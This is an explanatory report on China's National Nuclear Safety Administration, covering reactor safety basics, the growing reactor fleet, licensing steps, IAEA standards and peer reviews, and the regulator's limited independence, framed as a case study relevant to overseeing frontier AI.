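# China's Nuclear Safety Regulator, the 2021 Taishan Fuel Damage, and What They Suggest About Oversight of Frontier AI

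## What does China's nuclear power programme consist of, and who is responsible for its safety?

China has the world's second-largest fleet of nuclear power reactors, after the United States, and is building more than any other country. The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE), licenses and inspects all of them. It is unrelated to the American nuclear weapons agency with the same initials. The Chinese NNSA drew unusual foreign attention in June 2021, when a leak revealed damaged fuel inside Taishan 1, a French-designed reactor in Guangdong province. The NNSA's record is a long case history of the Chinese state regulating a hazardous technology that it also wants to expand quickly. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is another such technology.

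### How the reactors work

Nearly all China's reactors are pressurised water reactors. *China* (2020), a country profile from the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists four exceptions among the units running or under construction in mid-2020: two heavy-water reactors at Qinshan, a small fast reactor and a gas-cooled reactor.

The fuel is uranium oxide, in pellets about the size of a fingertip, stacked inside metal tubes about four metres long. A filled tube is called a fuel rod, and its wall is called the cladding. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fragments heat the pellet, and the split releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Pumps drive water past the rods to carry the heat away. This water is hotter than 300 °C, but a pressure of about 155 atmospheres keeps it liquid. It circulates through steam generators in a closed loop called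 the primary circuit. In the generators, heat passes through the walls of thousands of thin tubes into separate water at lower pressure, which boils into steam that drives the turbine.

Three barriers contain the intensely radioactive fragments that splitting uranium produces. The first is the cladding around the fuel. If it cracks, the gases xenon and krypton escape before anything else, so operators can detect a leaking rod by a rise in these "noble gases" in the cooling water. The second barrier is the steel of the primary circuit, and the third is the containment, the thick concrete building around the whole circuit. A reactor with a few leaking rods has lost only a small part of the first barrier and still has the other two, which is why plants everywhere may run with some leakage, up to a set limit. However, a burst steam generator tube can open a path past both the second and third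 barriers, because the tubes are part of the primary circuit and the steam on their other side leaves the containment on its way to the turbine.

A scram is an emergency shutdown. Operators, or an automatic system that detects an abnormal reading, drop neutron-absorbing control rods into the core, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. But the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and releasing heat. Just after shutdown, they give off six or seven percent of the reactor's full heat output. In a reactor of Taishan 1's size, that is around 300 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. In 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima in Japan shut down as designed when an earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out their cooling.

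Governments rate the seriousness of such events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 means no safety significance. Levels 1 to 3 are an anomaly, an incident and a serious incident, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents with increasingly wide consequences. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. The criteria cover doses to people and releases to the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant and, for events that harmed nobody, how many layers of protection remained. The national authority of the country where an event happens judges which level to assign, and the IAEA advises against using the levels to compare safety between countries.

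### The size of the fleet

Qinshan, on the coast south of Shanghai, sent China's first nuclear electricity to the grid in 1991, and two reactors imported from France followed at Daya Bay in 1994. Growth was slow at first, with only eleven units in commercial operation by mid-2010, based on the start dates in the IAEA profile. According to IAEA (2025), the number reached 32 in 2016 and 59 in July 2025, when another 32 were under construction.

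Counts of China's reactors for 2026 differ, mostly because sources count different things. A reactor receives its operating licence before any fuel is loaded, then needs some months of testing before it enters commercial operation. In August 2026 the head of the NNSA, Dong Baotong, said that 65 units held operating licences. That figure included some units not yet in commercial operation. Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) repeats it, along with Dong's expectation that the number will approach 100 by 2030. Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* (2026) gives a count for the start of November of 64 units in operation and 56 more under construction or approved.

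The figure of 56 includes both reactors under construction and reactors approved but not started. The most recent separate figures are from April, when the industry association counted 60 units in commercial operation, 36 under construction and 16 approved but not started, according to Jiemian's *China's nuclear capacity reaches 125 GW, world's largest, industry report says*. Those add up to 112, and the eight reactors the government approved in July bring the total to 120, which matches November's figure. According to Newsgd's *China's nuclear power industry comes closer to large-scale development*, senior officials expected 70 operational units by the end of 2026, but with 64 running in November, that looks reachable only if they were counting licences.

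Despite this construction, nuclear power still supplies a small part of China's electricity. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) gives the industry association's figure for 2025 as 4.82 percent. *我国核电工程建设规模稳居全球第一*, a Science and Technology Daily report by 刘 (2026), gives the National Energy Administration's figure as 4.6 percent. The share was already 4.88 percent in 2019, so nuclear output has only roughly kept pace with demand.

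The current five-year plan sets a target of about 110 gigawatts in operation by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Hualong One nuclear power unit starts operation in south China* (2026). Operating capacity in November 2026 was 68.6 gigawatts. To reach the target by the end of 2030, China would have to add about ten gigawatts a year, or eight or nine large reactors, each of which needs an operating licence from the NNSA. People in China and abroad are asking whether the agency's staff can keep up.

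### Who does what

The State Council, China's cabinet, decides which nuclear plants go ahead. Provincial authorities can approve a coal plant within the national construction plan, but nuclear projects go to the State Council's executive meeting, according to the IAEA profile. The meeting on 31 July 2026, chaired by Premier Li Qiang, approved eight reactors at four sites, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). The cabinet also suspended all new approvals five days after the Fukushima accident began and did not resume them until October 2012, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*.

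Several bodies below the cabinet, the State Council, share the work. The National Energy Administration writes the development plans for nuclear power and gives its opinion on major projects before they reach the State Council. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) is responsible for the nuclear industry as a whole. It drafts policy and industrial standards, oversees the fuel cycle, and deals with foreign governments and the IAEA. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China*, the CAEA and the industry ministry both helped to draft the Atomic Energy Law, which has been in force since January 2026. The NNSA issues and revokes licences and carries out inspections. Its head is a vice minister of the environment ministry, which has recently set up separate departments for the safety of nuclear construction and of nuclear operation.

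Several agencies share responsibility for nuclear emergencies. According to the IAEA profile, which describes the position in 2020, the CAEA takes the lead in managing a nuclear accident, the National Energy Administration organises emergency management at the power plants, and the National Health Commission handles the medical response. The NNSA approves the plants' emergency plans in advance.

State-owned companies own and run the reactors. The two largest are China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN), the majority owner of Taishan. State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC) is a distant third. China Huaneng Group has a gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan and a majority share in the newer half of the Changjiang plant in Hainan. CGN managed 31 operating units in August 2026, about half the national fleet, according to a company stock exchange statement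 quoted in World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones* (2026). The cabinet that wants more reactors, the planners, the builders and the inspectors all belong to the same state.

The Nuclear Safety Law, which took effect on 1 January 2018, divides responsibility for safety among plant operators, suppliers and government bodies. The articles cited here come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's English text, *The Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). Article 5 gives the plant's operator overall responsibility for safety, as most countries' laws do. Suppliers of equipment and services are responsible for what they provide, and Article 36 requires foreign firms that design or make safety equipment for Chinese plants to register with the regulator. Taishan's operator is a joint venture in which the French state utility EDF holds 30 percent, and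 EDF's subsidiary Framatome designed the reactor and supplies its fuel. Article 6 makes the NNSA responsible for regulation but also gives the energy and industry authorities safety duties, which it does not specify.

### From site to operation

A plant needs a decision from the NNSA at each main stage of its life. Under the 2018 law, the first three decisions come before the plant produces any power.

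The operator first studies the site's geology, earthquake risk, water, climate and population and submits a safety analysis, and the NNSA replies with a written opinion. The operator then applies for a construction licence, which lasts up to ten years, by submitting a preliminary safety analysis of the design, an environmental assessment and its arrangements for quality control. Once the plant is complete, the operator needs an operating licence before it can load fuel for the first time, and applies with a final safety analysis and an emergency plan. The operating licence runs for the reactor's design lifetime. An operator that wants to continue beyond that must apply five years before the licence expires. Dismantling the plant requires another application.

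The NNSA does not do all of the technical review itself. Article 33 requires it to give that work to support organisations with no conflict of interest. Its main support organisation is the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center. Once the review ends, the NNSA has twenty days to license a plant that meets the requirements. For construction and operating licences, it must also consult other central authorities and the provincial government, which have three months to reply.

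Taipingling 2, a CGN reactor in Guangdong, recently went through the whole sequence. The first and third dates below come from the IAEA profile, the second and fourth from Xinhua, and the rest from World Nuclear News.

| Date | Step | Whose step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2018 | Opinion on the site | NNSA |
| April 2019 | Approval of the project | State Council |
| 25 December 2019 | Construction permit for units 1 and 2 | NNSA |
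| October 2020 | Construction of unit 2 begins | CGN |
| July 2025 | Hot tests, before fuel loading, completed | CGN |
| 30 April 2026 | Operating licence | NNSA |
| 3 May 2026 | All 177 fuel assemblies in place | CGN |
| 25 June 2026 | First sustained chain reaction | CGN |
| 4 July 2026 | Connection to the grid | CGN |
| 3 August 2026 | Commercial operation, after a 168-hour test run | CGN |

The State Council gave Taishan 3 and 4 political approval in April 2025, eight months before the NNSA ruled on construction. CGN still needed the NNSA's construction permit and said at the time that it would start building once it had it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *China approves 10 new reactors*. Builders poured the first concrete for Taishan 3 on 25 November 2026, nineteen months after the State Council's approval, according to *中国在运核电规模2030年前有望成为世界第一* (林, 2026), an article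 in the business outlet Yicai.

The NNSA can also approve a project before the State Council does, and either body can delay it because both must consent. According to the World Nuclear Association, the first CAP1400, a large Chinese design derived from an American one, received its final NNSA approvals in September 2014 after a seventeen-month review. The builder was ready to pour concrete that December but had to wait for the State Council. Construction began only in about June 2019, partly because a related American design was having trouble with its coolant pumps.

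Companies start building soon after they receive a construction permit. Work on Taipingling 1 began one day after the NNSA issued its permit, and the IAEA profile shows the same gap at Fuqing 5 and Fangchenggang 3. This suggests that builders wait for the permit. It is weaker evidence of how hard the permit is to get, since a company with crews and concrete ready must have had a good idea of when it would be issued.

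The NNSA licensed Taishan 1 under an older procedure, in which it first approved fuel loading and later issued a separate operating licence. The 2018 law merged the two, as the legal publisher Conventus Law explains, but the older procedure remained in use for a time. The NNSA let Taishan 1 load fuel in April 2018, and the reactor entered commercial operation that December, almost four months before it received its operating licence on 4 April 2019. The same licence covered Taishan 2, which had not yet started its first chain reaction. In October 2019, the MEE's *核动力厂、研究堆、核燃料循环设施安全许可程序规定* (2019) replaced the procedural rules of 1993.

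The NNSA's control continues after it issues a licence. Under Article 27, an operator needs the NNSA's authorisation to change important safety equipment, approved safety procedures, or the plant's "operational limits and conditions", the values within which the reactor must stay. The 2021 dispute over Taishan 1 centred on such a limit.

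## How far does China follow international nuclear safety standards?

China's written rules follow international nuclear safety standards closely. The NNSA models most of its main safety rules on IAEA standards, and teams of foreign regulators have confirmed this more than once. But China can take many years to add a new IAEA standard to its rules, and the foreign reviews of its practice are short, voluntary and only partly public.

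### How an IAEA standard becomes a Chinese rule

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers: a short set of principles, requirements for what a country should achieve, and guides on how to achieve it. The standards bind a country running its own reactors only if it writes them into its own rules.

China's system has a similar structure. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), the report of a team of foreign regulators, describes laws at the top, followed by State Council regulations and then ministry rules, all of them legally binding. Below these are safety guides, which recommend methods. The binding nuclear safety regulations are labelled HAF and the guides HAD, both abbreviations of the Chinese names. For example, the 1991 version of the design code, HAF 102, sets out what a design must achieve and leaves the methods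 to the guides.

The guides are advisory, but a company that uses other methods must first prove to the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) that they are just as safe, according to the foreword of one guide, *Seismic Design and Verification of Nuclear Power Plants* (1996). Guides also supply detail that the regulations lack. The NNSA drafted a new guide on plant modifications in 2022 because, according to its drafting note, the binding rules gave operators and regional inspectors no detailed criteria for deciding which modifications mattered for safety. That had become a problem as the number of reactors grew and modifications became more numerous.

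China's operating code, HAF 103, is a good example of how the country draws on IAEA standards. It covers the testing and running of reactors, including the operating limits at issue in the Taishan dispute. According to *核动力厂调试和运行安全规定（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2021), the NNSA's drafting note for a new version, the 2004 code was modelled on an IAEA standard from 2000. When the IAEA replaced that standard in 2011, the NNSA compared the new text with its own code but put off updating the code, because the IAEA would have to revise its text again to include the lessons of Fukushima.

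The IAEA's second revision came out in 2016. The NNSA compared its code with the IAEA standard again in 2017, then set up a drafting group in 2018 and commissioned ten studies on subjects such as ageing equipment and operating limits. It had a draft by the end of 2019. In August 2020 it consulted 29 organisations, including government bodies, research institutes and nuclear companies, and received 197 comments. An expert committee reviewed the text twice and asked for 75 specific changes in the first review. The draft for wider consultation was ready in November 2021, five years after the IAEA standard and seventeen years after the code it was meant to replace.

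The drafters adopted only the new IAEA requirements that suited China's conditions, including new sections on control rooms, water chemistry and preparing for decommissioning. They adjusted the IAEA's wording on ageing equipment to fit Chinese experience and borrowed some ideas from American regulation. The draft also now counts the actions an operator must take after breaching an operating limit as part of the limits themselves. This change is relevant to the Taishan case, but the drafting note attributes it to the IAEA standard and does not mention Taishan.

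The delay matters less than the dates suggest, because the NNSA filled the gap with other documents. It issued technical requirements for post-Fukushima improvements in 2012, a policy on extending operating licences in 2015 and one on maintenance in 2017. But it labelled the last two "for trial implementation", which is a weaker basis for enforcement than a binding code. And a 2022 NNSA technical document on test programmes for new reactors was still based on the 2004 code and a guide from 1987. The foreign regulators who visited in 2010 had already noticed that some Chinese rules were late because the drafters were waiting for the IAEA to update its standards, and they advised China not to wait.

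The quality-assurance code, HAF 003, is older still. It has been in force since 1991, and the environment ministry announced a revision only on 18 March 2026, according to *China Signals Nuclear Market Expansion with HAF003 QA Reform* (2026), an article by the compliance consultancy Cisema. The ministry wants the new version to connect every stage of a plant's life and address known weak points, but it had not specified any new requirements when it announced the revision. The IAEA replaced its own quality-assurance format in 2006 with broader requirements on how an organisation manages safety.

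### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

China is also bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty with 98 parties that has been in force since 1996. Every three years, each party has to report on the safety of its nuclear plants and answer questions from the others. Under the Convention's review guidelines, the report is a self-assessment and the review is meant to help countries learn from one another.

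According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), reports for the latest review round were due on 1 September 2025, written questions by 15 December and answers by 16 March 2026. Countries submitted 5,481 written questions in total. The parties then met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April, divided into seven groups. Each group discussed its members' reports and agreed a written review of each one.

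China was one of eleven countries that submitted their reports late, and the only one of them that operates nuclear power plants. A late report gives the other parties less time to read it before they send in their questions. China's report was also not among the twelve on the IAEA's public website at the time of the meeting. The IAEA was due to post the others in late July 2026, except where a country objected, but no public copy of China's had been found by early December.

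China has made some such reports public. Its 2024 report under the separate treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste is on the IAEA's website, as is China's *Seventh National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2016). The seventh report is more than 200 pages long and has appendices listing operational events at Chinese plants, radiation doses to workers and the outside reviews each plant had received.

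It is hard to establish how the 2026 meeting judged China's safety record. GMT8 Press' *The Chinese national report received high praise from all parties* (2026), which relays the official account, says the other parties "highly praised" China's performance in its review on 17 April. Dong Baotong, the head of the NNSA, told China Daily the same month that international reviews had identified several Chinese practices as good practices for others to follow. The public summary neither confirms nor contradicts these accounts, because it gives totals for all countries together, including 22 good practices and 164 challenges, without showing which country received which. It also records that the groups judged their members by different methods, despite checklists meant to prevent this. Dong had presented China's previous report in March 2023, according to CGTN's *China presents national report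 on nuclear safety to IAEA* (2023).

### How an IRRS mission works

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is a more thorough check on the NNSA. At a host government's invitation, the IAEA brings together regulators from other countries to review the host's regulator. Some months before the visit, the mission's leaders spend two days with the regulator agreeing what to cover. For China's 2010 review, they left out transport, medical exposure and nuclear security. The regulator then fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against IAEA standards and sends the results to the reviewers, who read them before they travel, along with supporting documents and a plan for improvement.

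The visit lasts about two weeks. The reviewers interview the regulator's staff, other government departments and nuclear companies, and go along on some inspections. They compare what they find with the IAEA standards and write up recommendations, milder suggestions, and good practices that other countries might copy. In the 2010 report, each recommendation or suggestion comes with the passage of the IAEA standard it is based on. The government receives the final report about three months after the visit.

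Some years later, a follow-up team reviews each of the earlier recommendations and suggestions. It closes those the host has dealt with and leaves the rest open. It can also close one before the work is complete if it has seen progress and is confident that the host will finish.

### The missions of 2010, 2016 and 2025

China received IAEA reviews of an earlier type in 2000 and 2004, and has had three IRRS missions since.

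| | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Full review | Follow-up | Full review |
| Dates | 19–30 July | 29 August–8 September | Twelve days, to 11 July |
| Team | 17 foreign regulators, 4 IAEA staff | 13 experts | 20 foreign regulators, 4 IAEA staff |
| Reactors in operation | 11 | 32 | 59 |
| Nuclear power plants visited | Qinshan | Fuqing | One, not named |
| Outcome | 39 recommendations, 40 suggestions | 71 of the 79 closed, 3 new recommendations | Total not announced |

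The 2010 team found that China's rules were comprehensive and drew heavily on IAEA standards, but were scattered across many documents and somewhat out of date for a country planning to have around a hundred reactors built or under construction by 2020. It wanted the government to pass a nuclear safety law and an atomic energy law quickly, and the NNSA to get better at checking companies' safety analyses itself. It also raised concerns about the NNSA's staffing and place in government, which later sections cover.

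By 2016 China had dealt with most of the IAEA's recommendations and suggestions. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) calls the NNSA "an effective and credible regulatory body" and judges that it acted promptly after Fukushima. Of the 39 recommendations, the review team closed 30 as complete and another three because it was confident China would finish the work. Of the 40 suggestions, it closed 32 as complete and six on confidence. The eight findings left open included the request for the two laws, neither of which had passed, and the request for a national strategy on radioactive waste. On waste, the team found firm plans for the next few years but none for the long term. The IAEA warns against using such counts to score a regulator or compare countries.

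The new recommendations in 2016 were narrower. The most relevant to the reactor fleet was that the NNSA should set out how it would review applications to run a plant beyond its original licence. Because the nuclear programme had grown so much since 2010, the team also encouraged China to invite another full review, which took place in 2025.

In July 2025 the leader of the new team, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, described the NNSA as "strong, competent and trusted". In its announcement, the IAEA commended the NNSA's use of AI tools in safety oversight and its regular high-level meetings with the industry. It also listed four areas for improvement, including clearer plans for protecting people in an emergency and a better process for keeping Chinese rules in line with the latest IAEA standards, which the history of HAF 103 also suggests is needed.

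The other two requests concern the NNSA's daily work. The team asked for a documented process for drawing up inspection plans. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether the NNSA sends its inspectors where the risks are greatest, though the inspections themselves may still be good. The team also asked for a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that determine, for example, whether a worker who notices a mistake reports it. These are fairly basic gaps for a country that had by then been regulating commercial reactors for more than thirty years.

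It is difficult to judge from a press release how serious the team thought these gaps were. The Chinese government was due to receive the full report around October 2025 and said it planned to make it public, as the IAEA had done with the 2010 and 2016 reports. No public copy had turned up by early December 2026, although one posted without announcement on a Chinese government website would be easy to miss.

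### Reviews of individual plants

The IAEA also reviews individual plants, through missions by its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART). In June 2025 an IAEA team spent 17 days at San'ao, a new CGN plant in Zhejiang province that had not yet loaded fuel. The team praised management's commitment to safety and some of the plant's digital tools. But it asked the plant to train staff better in preventing mistakes, follow the rules for working near live electrical equipment more consistently, and finish formalising its guidelines for severe accidents, including the use of mobile emergency equipment.

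A review of the regulator would be unlikely to produce practical findings like these. However, the IAEA says that an OSART mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor a full assessment of a plant's safety.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry set up after Chernobyl, runs a parallel system in which staff from one company's plants review another's. WANO shares its plant reports only with its members. It also collects performance indicators for every reactor, and China's 2016 report under the Convention lists those for Chinese reactors in an appendix.

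### How much peer review can show

Chinese officials emphasize these reviews. In a 2019 white paper on nuclear safety, the government cited the four IAEA reviews between 2000 and 2016 as "giving full recognition" to China's good practices. The IRRS reports do include praise, but they also include dozens of requests for change.

The reviews have limits. The host decides when to invite a team, and the review starts from the host's self-assessment. None of the three IRRS teams visited more than one nuclear power plant, so they can vouch mostly for the regulatory system rather than for conditions across the fleet. Teams sometimes have to take the host's word. In 2016, reviewers checking whether the draft Nuclear Safety Law protected the regulator's independence saw a 2013 version because the current draft was not yet public. Chinese officials assured them that the current draft still contained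 the key principles. Teams also cannot force a government to act, as the missing waste strategy showed.

The 2021 Taishan leak happened during the nine years between the IAEA's last two missions. The IAEA did not mention the leak when it announced the latest mission's results in 2025, so it is unclear whether the team looked into it.

Defenders of peer review reply that these criticisms misunderstand its purpose. The IAEA presents IRRS missions as a way to strengthen regulators, while each country remains responsible for its own safety. The 2025 team took China's invitation as a sign of openness. A regulator that volunteers for review wants help with its problems, so it has a reason to admit them and less reason to hide them than it would in a compulsory audit.

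The 2016 mission gives this reply some support. NNSA officials told the reviewers that the NNSA had agreed with the health authorities to coordinate better on protecting workers from radiation. But when the reviewers visited an irradiation facility, they learned that a third agency, responsible for workplace safety, had taken on overlapping duties without coordinating with the NNSA, so they refused to close two findings. The reviewers therefore do not simply repeat what their hosts tell them. However, nobody had much reason to conceal this administrative muddle, so catching it does not show that a team would discover something its hosts wanted to hide.

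Reviews may also help a regulator get what it wants from its own government. The 2004 mission noted China's plans for a nuclear safety law, and the 2010 team urged the government to hurry. The NNSA, which was leading the drafting, submitted a text in 2013. The 2016 team refused to close the 2010 recommendation until the law had passed. The legislature adopted the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) on 1 September that year. It is impossible to say how much the foreign pressure contributed, but the reviewers and the NNSA both wanted the law passed.

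### Who reports events to the IAEA

Countries share reports of events at their nuclear plants through an IAEA database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, so that others can avoid the same mistakes. The 2010 team found that China's reports came from the CAEA, the body responsible for the nuclear industry, and that nobody required the NNSA to contribute. The team worried that reports written without the safety regulator might leave out important details. It recommended that the NNSA take over as China's coordinator for the system, and suggested that the regulator have its own line of communication with the IAEA. The CAEA then also handled China's duties under the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents.

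The follow-up team closed both findings in 2016, on rather weak grounds. The NNSA had told the IAEA that it wanted its own staff to serve as coordinator. In the meantime, the IAEA had given it access to upload reports directly and had invited it to that October's meeting of national coordinators. The NNSA could now report an event without going through the CAEA, but the 2016 report does not record that it had become the coordinator, which was the original recommendation. By then the NNSA also had its own staff at China's mission to the IAEA in Vienna, although the CAEA still led the mission on nuclear matters. The team called this arrangement "not optimal", but saw no evidence that it had interfered with the NNSA's contact with the IAEA.

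## How independent is the regulator?

The NNSA is independent of the agencies that promote nuclear power in China, but not of the leaders who oversee all of them. It has its own legal powers and chain of command. But its money comes through a ministry, the Communist Party chooses its head, and neither of China's two main nuclear laws protects that person if they make an unwelcome decision.

### What independence means

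The IAEA treats independence as a basic condition of nuclear safety. The second of its ten safety principles, which the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* repeats, calls for "an independent regulatory body". The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1, 2010, since revised) gives the details. A government that follows this standard must let the regulator make safety decisions without undue pressure and keep it separate from bodies whose duties or interests could sway those decisions. The regulator also needs enough authority, staff and money. It can still be part of the government, as nearly all nuclear regulators are.

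Legal separation from the promoters of nuclear power is the easiest part of a regulator's independence to check, because it shows on an organisation chart. Japan's regulator lacked it before Fukushima because it sat inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Control of budgets and senior appointments is harder to see. People who want more reactors may have that control even when the regulator is outside the promoting ministry. It is hardest to observe whether officials feel free to refuse a powerful company, because there is no record of refusals they were afraid to make.

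### The NNSA since 1984

The government founded the NNSA in 1984, seven years before China's first reactor sent power to the grid. In 1986 the State Council's regulations on civilian nuclear facilities authorized it to issue and revoke licences and to investigate accidents, and provided that it would exercise its supervisory power independently. Article 1 lists the smooth development of nuclear energy among the regulations' aims.

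In 1998 the government merged the NNSA into the national environmental protection agency as a department, and that agency became a ministry in 2008. The NNSA kept its title, but the foreign regulators who reviewed it for the IAEA in 2010 found that it existed "as a name rather than a real body". The vice minister in charge of it also ran the ministry's large ecology department. The NNSA had no single point of contact at headquarters for its six regional offices, and it shared personnel and finance services with the rest of the ministry.

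The 2010 team found no problem with the NNSA's independence, because the environment ministry is separate from the parts of government that promote nuclear energy. That finding concerned only whom the NNSA reported to. The team did see obstacles to the NNSA directing its own people and resources. A government-wide plan, reviewed every five years, fixed its structure, and each year it had to ask the environment minister for the staff and money it needed. The team therefore asked the government to turn the NNSA into a "real integrated regulatory Authority" within the ministry, under a vice minister who would concentrate on safety.

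The government responded by enlarging the NNSA but did not separate it from the ministry. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016), the single nuclear department had become three: one for coordination, emergencies and equipment; one for reactors; and one for fuel, waste and radiation sources. The three department heads and a chief engineer served as deputies to the vice minister. The budget for nuclear and radiation regulation had risen from 11 million yuan in 2010 to 45 million. The IAEA team closed its recommendation because it judged that the NNSA could now do everything a regulator needs to do. The NNSA still shared its personnel and finance services with the ministry.

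Even the NNSA's place in the hierarchy is somewhat unclear. The 2010 team understood that the agency reported to the State Council through the environment minister. *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, by Lam, Cheung and colleagues, describes the NNSA as administratively part of the ministry but reporting directly to the State Council. The paper argues that this position creates doubt about who is responsible for carrying out safety duties.

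### Who signs a licence

Several groups review a licence application, which makes it difficult for one official to push through a bad one. As the IAEA team described the procedure in 2010, a technical support organisation, usually the Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center, reviews the company's safety case. Staff in the ministry's nuclear departments then check the results and draft the licence. On some questions they consult an advisory committee of about 100 experts, and the vice minister signs only after the committee gives a favourable opinion.

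The arrangement had weaknesses in 2010. The committee included people from nuclear power plants, although it excluded members from discussions of plants they had ties to. Its chairman was the vice minister who signed the licences. The Center used subcontractors with links to the operating companies, and the NNSA had no formal agreements with its outside support organisations to prevent conflicts of interest.

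By 2016 the NNSA required outside reviewers to declare that they had no conflict of interest, and its contracts barred them from work that might create one. The National Audit Office checked that the NNSA followed its own procedure. The law that the National People's Congress passed in 2017 made an expert committee compulsory. Article 34 requires the regulator to consult the committee on safety plans, standards and technical decisions about major safety issues, but not to obtain its consent.

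The 2010 team also learned that no one had ever asked for a review of an NNSA decision about a nuclear installation, although there had been appeals over smaller radiation facilities. The companies may have thought the decisions were fair, or they may have settled their differences with the regulator beforehand, since the NNSA met their top managers every year for what the team called open and frank discussions. Either way, outsiders have no record of a formal dispute to help them judge how the NNSA behaves when a large company objects.

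### What the two laws provide

The 2016 team wanted the Nuclear Safety Law, then a draft, to "unequivocally state the independence of the regulatory body". It was also concerned about the Atomic Energy Law, which the CAEA was drafting. It asked the government to make sure this law would not restrict the NNSA's powers, and recommended leaving safety entirely to the Nuclear Safety Law.

The Nuclear Safety Law only partly met the first request. Article 4 lists "independent regulation" as one of seven principles, but no article explains what the phrase requires, gives the regulator's head a fixed term or protects the regulator's budget. The law also does not name the NNSA. It refers only to "the nuclear safety regulatory authority under the State Council", so the State Council can move or reorganise the regulator without changing the law.

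The 1986 regulations were more direct, naming the NNSA and giving it independent use of its powers. However, a law passed by the legislature outranks State Council regulations, so the principle of independence now has a firmer legal basis. Article 72 of the law also allows inspectors to enter a site, read its records, question its staff and demand corrections on the spot. Nuclear Engineering International's *New nuclear safety law for China* described the law as increasing the NNSA's powers. The law professor Mingqing You (2018), in *Annual Review of Chinese Environmental Law Developments*, reads it as making nuclear safety mainly the environment ministry's responsibility.

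The legislature adopted the Atomic Energy Law on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. The law originated on the promotional side of government. Zhang Kejian, head of the CAEA and a vice minister of industry, presented the draft to the legislature in April 2024 as a way to regulate and promote the nuclear industry. Officials from the CAEA and the justice ministry later sat in on the legislative committee's sessions on the draft. The official accounts of those sessions mention nobody from the environment ministry, although the committee consulted central government departments at other meetings.

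Article 3 of the Atomic Energy Law requires everyone in the nuclear field to uphold the Communist Party's leadership and to balance development with safety. Article 27 commits the state to developing nuclear power actively, safely and in an orderly way. Article 38 repeats the seven principles of the 2017 law, including independent regulation. But its next paragraph gives the job of regulating nuclear safety to both the safety regulator and the authority in charge of the nuclear industry, each within its own remit. Under the 2017 law, only the safety regulator had that job, and the industry authority had a vaguer duty to administer "nuclear safety work".

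The change probably matters less for power reactors than the wording suggests. The industry authority already handles matters such as nuclear fuel production and the physical security of nuclear material, and the fines in the new law are mostly for breaches in these areas. Late in the process, a government department the official account does not name asked for a clause linking the new law to the existing safety rules. As a result, Article 30 requires anyone who designs, builds or runs a reactor to obey those rules. But the law does not define the boundary between the two authorities' remits, and this is the kind of overlap the 2016 team had warned against. IAEA legal advisers visited China in May 2025, between the second and third readings, but the final text still has two safety regulators. When the law took effect, Xinhua's *Nuclear energy sector provides safe, clean power for China's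 green development* (2026) described it as national-level support for developing nuclear energy.

### State owners, Party appointments and growth targets

Critics doubt that any Chinese agency can be independent when the state owns the companies the agency regulates. The Party's Organization Department controls appointments to vice-ministerial posts and to the top jobs at the largest state companies. Rank matters a great deal in Chinese government, and the chairman of China National Nuclear Corporation has the same vice-ministerial rank as the head of the NNSA.

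The head of the NNSA can also hope for promotion. Li Ganjie, who led it during the 2010 and 2016 reviews, became environment minister in 2017 and ran the Organization Department from 2023 to 2025. The prospect of promotion should help attract capable people, but it also means that the person who signs reactor licences may depend for their next job on leaders who want the reactors built.

Those leaders have set ambitious targets for growth. In 2010 the NNSA expected about eight applications a year to build new reactors over the following five years. The environment ministry has its own reason to want new reactors. Chinese officials told the IAEA's 2016 review team that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear energy was a way of dealing with air pollution, one of the government's top priorities. In the same discussion, the reviewers stressed that a regulator should tell the public about the risks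 and how it controls them, and that its public relations should not aim to "protect" nuclear power.

Lam and colleagues add that responsibility for nuclear power is spread over many bodies whose duties sometimes overlap, which makes it hard for the public to tell who decides what. They drew on official documents and 234 articles from state-run newspapers but did not interview officials. Much of their criticism of the NNSA comes from the 2010 review, so it predates the reforms that the 2016 team approved. The critics have shown that the NNSA's superiors have the means and a motive to pressure it. They have not documented a case in which such pressure changed a safety decision, though some suspect that it did in the dispute over Taishan 1's operating limit.

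The government's white paper *Nuclear Safety in China* (China Daily, 2019) says that China has ensured independent regulation by strengthening technical support and building up a professional team. Expertise lets a regulator check a company's calculations instead of having to trust them, which is part of independence, but it does not protect officials from their superiors.

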